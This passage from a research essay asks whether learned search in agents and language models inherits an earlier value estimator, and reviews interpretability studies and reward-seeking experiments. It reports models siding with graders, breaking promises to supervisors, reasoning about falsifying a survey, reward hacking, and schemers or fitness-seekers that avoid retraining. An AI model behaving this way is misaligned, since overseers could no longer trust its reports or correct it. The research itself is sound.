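Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, an AI formulates problems and calls a search subroutine to solve them. In the other, the whole AI is a search with a single goal, and he saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth meant the first design. Shah agreed that it was plausible and had no strong reason to think retargeting would fail there, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part. Shah also doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search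 by editing their brain. Wentworth thought this would basically work, although he conceded that most people act mostly on cached solutions.

Another participant offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could in principle aim to keep as many pawns as possible, but its evaluation of positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for that, so it would need new ones learned from scratch. Wentworth accepted that specialized heuristics are much faster, but replied that AIs built around them would not be general, and that he expected general ones to carry most of the risk. On this argument, the kind of search a model learns depends on how varied its goals were in training. The maze agent was trained on only one goal, so it should look more like Stockfish. A search with a replaceable goal is much more useful to a language model trained on thousands of kinds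 of task.

### Search aimed at reward

Toward the end of the exchange, Shah asked a question that also applies to the inheritance claim. If an AI would still work after someone hardwired "human values" as its target, why wouldn't training already have hardwired "reward", a concept that a fairly smart AI presumably has? In his reply, Wentworth explained which call of the search he wanted to retarget, but not why training would leave that target open.

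One answer, from Thane Ruthenis's argument for an interim objective, is that the concept is missing when the search forms. This is plausible for an agent that has seen only mazes, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on text about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. For such a model, "what the grader will accept" may be as available as any value estimate, and may correlate better with reward.

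A tendency to work out what the grader rewards also applies more widely than any one proxy. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own useful proxy. The tendency can help on all of them, so training can strengthen it on every kind of task, but can strengthen each proxy on only one. This advantage is smaller if developers reuse a handful of graders, because one proxy per grader is then enough. It is also reduced by the time needed to work out what a grader rewards, which a ready-made proxy saves.

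These considerations come from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), in which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to predict what an AI will want without making claims about its internal parts. They ask which motivations produce behaviour that leads training to give those motivations more influence. "Motivation" here means a pattern in behaviour, which need not correspond to an evaluator or a loop. They describe three families of motivations that would gain as much influence as possible. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or something closely tied to being selected. *Schemers* want something else in the long run and earn reward so that they reach deployment with their influence intact. The third family is a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn as much reward as the others.

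Mallen and Shlegeris compare their method loosely to Bayesian inference, with selection as the evidence and everything else, such as simplicity and speed, as the prior. For the maze agent, selection barely distinguishes between wanting keys to use on chests, wanting opened chests and wanting reward, because all three earn about the same reward in the training mazes. Which motivation the agent ends up with therefore depends mostly on the prior. The inheritance claim can be read as saying that this prior favors the motivation built on the earlier estimator because the estimator was learned first. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this sort of dependence on history somewhat plausible, and say that their model will not help much if the dependence is strong.

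### What the maze agent would do

The table shows what four versions of the maze agent would do. In the "goal as input" column, the goal-setting part normally makes opening chests the goal. In the "proposer" column, a sound evaluator receives unsound suggestions. Each agent correctly interprets the signs and messages it receives, and its parameters stay frozen unless the table mentions training.

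| Question | Inherited estimator | Goal as input | Proposer | Concept of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which proxies appear? | Keys, which came before reward in training | Any goal the goal-setting part wrongly learned to pass on, such as "hold a key" | Familiar kinds of route, most of which pass through keys | Flaws in the scoring, such as a bug that pays for reopening a chest |
| Does it pursue means as ends? | Yes, it gathers spare keys | No, it fetches one key per chest | It looks that way, because key routes crowd out the others | No, it leaves spare keys alone |
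| How far ahead does the goal reach? | As far as discounting allows: one key now beats ten distant chests | As far as the goal states: "open every chest" covers the maze | As far as the suggested routes run | To the end of the episode: ten distant chests beat one key |
| What if a sign says to leave the chests closed? | It keeps gathering keys | It leaves them closed, if the sign sets the goal | It changes only if the sign changes the suggestions | It opens them if it believes the program still pays |
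| What if it learns that the program now pays for closed chests? | It keeps gathering keys until new rewards change the scores | It changes only if the goal-setting part follows the pay | It changes only if the news changes the suggestions | It leaves them closed at once |
| What if someone sets the estimator's score for spare keys to zero? | It goes to the chest | It has the same destination, but may take longer to find a route | It changes little until training reshapes the proposer | It does not change |

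The entries on distance follow from the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, ten chests opened on the thirtieth step are worth 10 × 0.9²⁹, or about 0.47, which is less than the 0.8 for holding a key. An agent whose objective is the undiscounted total reward for the episode values them at 10.

A search aimed at reward doesn't have to look that far ahead, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes an AI that wants reward on the whole episode from one that wants the return on its current action. With γ at 0.9, the second would choose one chest now over ten on the thirtieth step, but it would still ignore spare keys. The two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of an episode and there is no discounting, as is common for language models. A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to keep its influence after training and will give up reward to do so. In the maze,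 it might avoid exploiting the reopening bug because developers who saw it do so would retrain it.

The last row tests the inheritance claim most directly, because the destination should change immediately only if the search takes its goal from the inherited estimator. The result would be harder to interpret in a network that combines the designs. In TD-MPC2, for example, the estimator trains the proposer, so the proposer could still favor keys after someone had removed their score from the estimator.

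### Models that follow their graders

Language models often cheat on graded tasks, but cheating alone doesn't show that a model is aiming at reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, which is unintended behaviour that earns high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what would earn reward and acting on it. A game-playing boat that spins in circles for points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example if it refrains from hardcoding answers only because a grader might catch it. An inherited estimator could easily produce the boat's behaviour, since points reliably followed circling.

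A better test is whether behaviour changes when only the model's beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed such beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy of a model learned that the automated grader prefers one coding style and that users, or the developer's leadership, prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's preferred style, the model can't simply be trying to please users by assuming that they agree with the grader.

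They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late checkpoints. Their choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and those for the other copy said the reverse.

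| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started, probably because they made honesty more salient.

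Training a model to hack its reward had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the key-and-door grids, the shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, note that this difference matches Redwood Research's view of how firmly each model had learned to hack. Redwood trained both reward-hacking versions.

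These results fit the "concept of reward" column best. The documents described what the grader wants but came with no rewards, so an estimator that had only recorded what used to precede reward would probably have changed little. A search with a replaceable goal also fits, if the part that sets the goal sets it to whatever the grader wants. A proposer with fixed habits fits badly, although one whose suggestions depend on beliefs about the grader would not.

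The inheritance claim can also accommodate the results. Fine-tuning on documents changes a model's parameters, which may include those of a value estimator, and an estimator could take beliefs about the grader as one of its inputs. But an estimator that rescores plans whenever those beliefs change already contains a concept of the grader. The search would then look for plans that the model predicts the grader will reward, and it would behave much the same whether or not its objective came from an earlier value estimator.

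Individual transcripts match other entries in the same column. A late o3 checkpoint, asked for a random odd number but also shown stray metadata about a grader that rewards even ones, answered 4, so its belief about the grader outweighed the instruction. In a transcript from OpenAI, a model deciding whether to falsify a survey reasons that it cares only about the grade for the current conversation, which fits a goal that ends with the episode. Researchers chose these examples because they were striking, but on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts and reasoned openly about the grader in only 30% to 32%.

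The experiments have limits as tests of a learned search. The measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval from a schemer that needs it for something else. It also gave the wrong result for one model with a known aim, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please users. That model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training. A model can also follow its grader without comparing plans, by using a learned rule such as "write what the grader likes". This difference matters because, as Mallen explains in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a capable AI that wants reward would look for new ways to get it when circumstances change, whereas one with a collection of habits fitted to its training tasks probably would not.

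## What has been found inside trained agents

A model that follows its grader might do so by searching or by habit, and its behaviour often fits both explanations, so several research groups have looked inside trained networks. They have found learned plans and, in one network, much of the mechanism that builds them. None has found a search that ranks its plans with an older value estimate. In the best-understood network, the value estimate probably depends on the plans instead.

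### An actor that ran past the place its critic valued most

Langosco and colleagues, who built the keys-and-chests experiment, also trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching it gave a reward of 10 and ended the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

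They then recorded the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor's goal matched these predictions, they let the agent pass through the end wall. If it had matched, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, although the critic's predictions peaked just before the wall.

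The two can differ because the actor never reads the critic's prediction. Training adjusts it only according to how much better or worse each move turns out than the critic predicted. In the simplest version, this difference is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the critic is exact, and the agent is ten steps from the coin. A step to the right gives an A of zero, and a step to the left gives about −0.74. The actor learns only from such comparisons, at places the agent visits in training. "Go right" and "go to the wall" fit them equally well, because no training level continued past the wall and so no comparison favoured stopping there. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function.

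The result rules out a simple version of the inheritance claim, in which an agent's goal is whatever its critic scores highly. It does not show what happens when a search uses the critic's scores directly. An agent searching that way would predict what lies beyond the wall and stop, because the critic scores it lower. The CoinRun agent kept running, so it was evidently not choosing its moves that way, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was searching at all. A passable wall would be a good test for an agent that does search.

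*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) reports that a critic used a proxy similar to the maze agent's count of keys. Naderi and colleagues made small changes to an agent's observations and recorded how the critic's predictions changed. The agent's inventory, which held tools such as swords and materials such as wood, had a large effect on the predictions. The critic was using the inventory to measure progress through the episode. This supports the premise that value estimators give high scores to things that usually accompany reward, but the CoinRun result is a reason not to assume that the actor pursues the same things.

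### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence about learned search comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network in these studies, called a DRC, runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. Its designers gave it no planner or world model, and it learned from reward alone.

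In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the network's activations for a square than from the agent's raw input describing the board. Across the whole board, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes appeared before the agent had moved, and became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for a few steps while the network kept computing.

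Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could take a short path or a long one, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. In example plans recorded after an edit, the agent planned the long route, which suggests that the edits changed more than its first move.

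The network also responds to changes in computing time as a search would. In one set of levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra computing time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three extra steps of computation to do so when it had length 14. During those steps, its plan grew backward from the far end until it reached the entrance, and the agent then pushed the first box out of the way.

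Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps to find out when this ability appears. The plans became readable early in training. Across these checkpoints, the more readable the plans were, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had time to think. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) found that most of the benefit of extra thinking appeared within the first 70 million steps of a separate 2-billion-step training run.

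### How the network builds a plan

A year later, several of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They examined the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board, and found that 59 of them hold the plan. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right.

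Planning begins with filters that respond to boxes and targets by activating a few squares next to them. Other filters extend these path fragments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. These filters extend a path more strongly straight ahead than around a turn. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path that has run into them and erase its last few steps, so that another route can grow from the last junction. If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the route with the stronger activation is left.

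Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. In another experiment, they changed the negative numbers at obstacles to positive ones. In the channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, this stopped the path from being erased in 85% of the cases they tested. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall.

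Four other networks trained from different random starting points have similar channels and filters. The study covered only this architecture and this game, though, and parts of the network remain unexplained, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the whole plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether a value estimate chooses among the plans

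The DRC's critic shares nearly all of its layers with the actor, which is the arrangement most favourable to the inheritance claim. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to predict the critic's output from the network's activations. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in that output, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41% to 79%. The researchers checked whether the single-square readings gave the values of different candidate plans and saw no such pattern. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and then select the one with the highest predicted value.

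They also suggested a simpler explanation for the critic's accuracy. The reward is −0.1 for each step, 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. With four boxes, a 30-step solution therefore returns 14 − 3 = 11 before discounting, and a 60-step solution returns 8. Once the network has a plan that solves the level, it can predict the return by counting the squares on the route. An average over the whole board recovered at least 95% of the variance in the critic's output, as one would expect if the critic counts squares. On this explanation, the finished critic in this network gets its estimate from the plan, which is the reverse of the order in the inheritance claim.

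Before the network could plan, the critic presumably predicted returns from something else, perhaps the number of boxes not yet on targets. Neither group measured when the critic became accurate or what it relied on at first. The mutual suppression that the network uses to select one route over another formed between 10 and 19 million steps into training, so the first 1% of the run is the period to examine.

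In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues answer the question of value differently, arguing that the numbers in the path channels themselves resemble a value function. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones, both spread along the paths, and the network selects the strongest path. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its learned value function differs harmlessly from the reward.

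In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two half-built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because its missing squares lay in a straight line and so the network added them with stronger activation. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short one. The long route takes six more pushes, which lowers the reward by 0.6, so a search that ranked complete routes by their predicted return would have rejected the long route both times. The network normally finds short routes only because they take fewer steps to build.

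The path activations can reasonably count as an evaluator, since they determine which route the network keeps. But they do not predict the return. They seem to be part of the planner, and there is no evidence that they existed before it. Most of the goal comes from where the plans start. Bush and colleagues likewise describe the implicit goal as connecting boxes to targets, and they found that the network forms such plans even in levels where they had removed the agent.

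A planner like this could still have the wrong goal. If the filters that start paths at targets respond to the colour red, a red floor tile would also start a path, and the agent might push a box there whatever the critic predicted. An engineer would have to change the filters or train the network on levels that contain red tiles, because correcting the critic would not help.

Sokoban is unusually well suited to a search without an inherited evaluator, because its targets are visible and every level has the same goal. In a game where the agent has to work out which of several outcomes is worth pursuing, the start of a plan would not determine its goal, and a value estimate would be more useful. The Sokoban results show that a learned search can work without an inherited evaluator even in a network that has a critic, but how often this happens elsewhere is unknown.

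### Changing goals without finding a planner

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect an agent in a more varied game, following John Wentworth's proposal to find a network's search and give it a new target. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Craftax seemed likely to encourage planning toward changeable goals because it rewards a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others.

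Probes on the agent's activations predicted its current goal accurately, but so did probes given only the agent's observations, because the right thing to do next was often obvious from the screen and the inventory. Moving the activations along the probes' directions also did not make the agent pursue other goals.

A second method worked better. Copies of the agent were trained for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and with a penalty for large changes to the parameters. Copying the parameters that had changed most into the original agent, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, was enough to make it do about as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

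The author doubts that this swaps one goal for another inside a search. The changed parameters probably strengthened habits the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. They also differed from goal to goal, so there was no common slot where any goal could be inserted. The author concludes that the agent has goal-directed reflexes that can be partly redirected, but no goal-directed long-range reasoning. This matters for any test of the inheritance claim, because an edit that makes an agent collect fewer keys does not by itself show that a search was using the edited score.

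### Look-ahead in chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies the network without the search, in a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Jenner and colleagues had earlier found signs that its choice of move depends on moves that would come later.

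A search must compare alternatives as well as look ahead. A network could represent a likely continuation because it recognizes the pattern, without comparing that continuation with others. These studies examine how information about later moves reaches the present choice, but they do not identify a value estimate that scores the alternatives. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. This matters for the premise that the estimator's scores decide which plan the search keeps, because even if a researcher found the look-ahead and whatever scores it, a learned prior elsewhere in the network might still determine the move.

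In chess programs of this type, errors in the value estimate can also affect which moves the network learns to propose, much as TD-MPC2's estimator shapes its proposer. In AlphaZero, whose design Leela follows, training shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves favored by the outer search, which uses the network's own estimate of who will win. Editing that estimate afterwards would not undo its earlier effects on the move probabilities.

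### Planning in language models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether language models writing a rhyming couplet choose the second line's rhyme word in advance. They used more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe at the break between the two lines could recover information about the coming rhyme, and it recovered more in larger models.

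Swapping activations between prompts then showed which ones affected the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. In this model, the influence passed from the first line's rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads (components that move information between words) accounted for about 90% of the effect. All the other models kept referring back to the rhyme word as they wrote, and hardly used the plan that the probe had found in them.

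*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies smaller choices, such as whether to write "a" or "an" before a noun the model has not yet written. Switching off the features that represent the coming noun made performance worse, and amplifying them improved it. Small models seldom had such features, while a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters had many. The evidence for some kind of planning in larger models is therefore fairly good.

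The planned rhyme is not evidence of an evaluator, though. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if an internal feature represents a later word and also affects the words before it. A model could meet this definition while representing only one candidate word, with no way to compare it with another. The planned rhyme looks more like a goal that one part of the model passes to the rest than the result of a search. Nobody has shown that the model considers several rhymes, or what would make it select one of them.

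Studies of language models, by contrast, have found value estimates but no search that uses them. To test the inheritance claim, researchers need a network that has both and a way to tell whether the search uses the estimates.

### A test that could settle the matter

A suitable test would use a game in which the value estimate makes a recognizable mistake. The maze with keys and chests would be better than Sokoban, where the planner's goal and the reward nearly coincide. The maze would need routes long enough for planning to help, and the agent would need to be a network like the DRC that has time to plan before it moves.

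1. Save the network often during early training, at least every million steps. The route-selecting structure in Sokoban took only about 9 million steps to form.
2. Find out when search appears. There should be readable plans, edits to those plans should change where the agent goes, and the agent should do better with extra time to think.
3. In a checkpoint from before that point, locate a value estimate in the layers that the actor uses. Pairs of mazes that differ only in whether the agent holds a spare key would show how the estimate responds to keys.
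4. Find the same estimate in the finished network. Training may have moved or replaced it, so a good match should reproduce the old estimate's particular mistakes, and not just predict the return.
5. Lower the score for spare keys in the finished network while it plans, before the agent moves. Then read the plan and watch whether the agent follows it.

Varying the size of the edit gives a more precise test than checking only whether behaviour changes. If an opened chest scores 1 and each spare key scores k, the search should switch from a route that collects n keys to one that opens the chest when k falls below 1/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two keys, about 0.33 for three, and 0.2 for five. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern, as would a habit of walking toward keys, unless the habit's strength depended on the same score. The researchers could also raise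 the score of a worthless object, such as a lamp, and see whether the agent plans routes that collect lamps.

The experiment would also need controls. Random edits of the same size should have little effect. Editing only the critic's final output should change nothing, because the actor does not take it as input. After a successful edit, the agent should still navigate the maze efficiently, since only its destination should have changed.

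| Result | What it would mean for the inheritance claim |
|---|---|
| The old estimate is still there, and plans switch at the predicted scores | Strong support: the search still selects by an estimator that came before it |
| The edit changes plans soon after search appears but not at the end of training | The estimator supplied a starting objective, and training later replaced it |
| Plans follow an estimate that formed only together with the search | Evidence against inheritance, although the search does use a value estimate |
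| The critic's predictions change but the plans do not | Evidence against, especially if edits to where plans start do change the destination |
| The first move changes but the plan does not | The estimate affects a habit, and the search does not use it |

If an edit meant to change the maze agent's value predictions left its plans unchanged, that result would need careful interpretation. The language models that Luo and colleagues tested barely responded to one value-based edit, but another raised one model's average reward on the shopping site from 0.358 to 0.452. Researchers who tried only the first edit might have concluded that the model could not use value information. Researchers testing the maze agent should first show that their edit changes the network's own value predictions as intended.

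Even after a positive result, the old estimator and the finished search might have come to overrate keys separately, because both learned from the same mazes. A second experiment could test this by first training one network on mazes where keys accompany reward and another on mazes where lamps do. Before search appeared in either network, the researchers would move both to the same mazes, where picking up an extra key or lamp would barely reduce reward. If the first network's finished search then pursued keys and the second's pursued lamps, and editing the old estimate removed the difference, the early estimator would be the most likely cause. If both searches ended up with the same goal, the later mazes would have mattered more than what the networks first learned to value.
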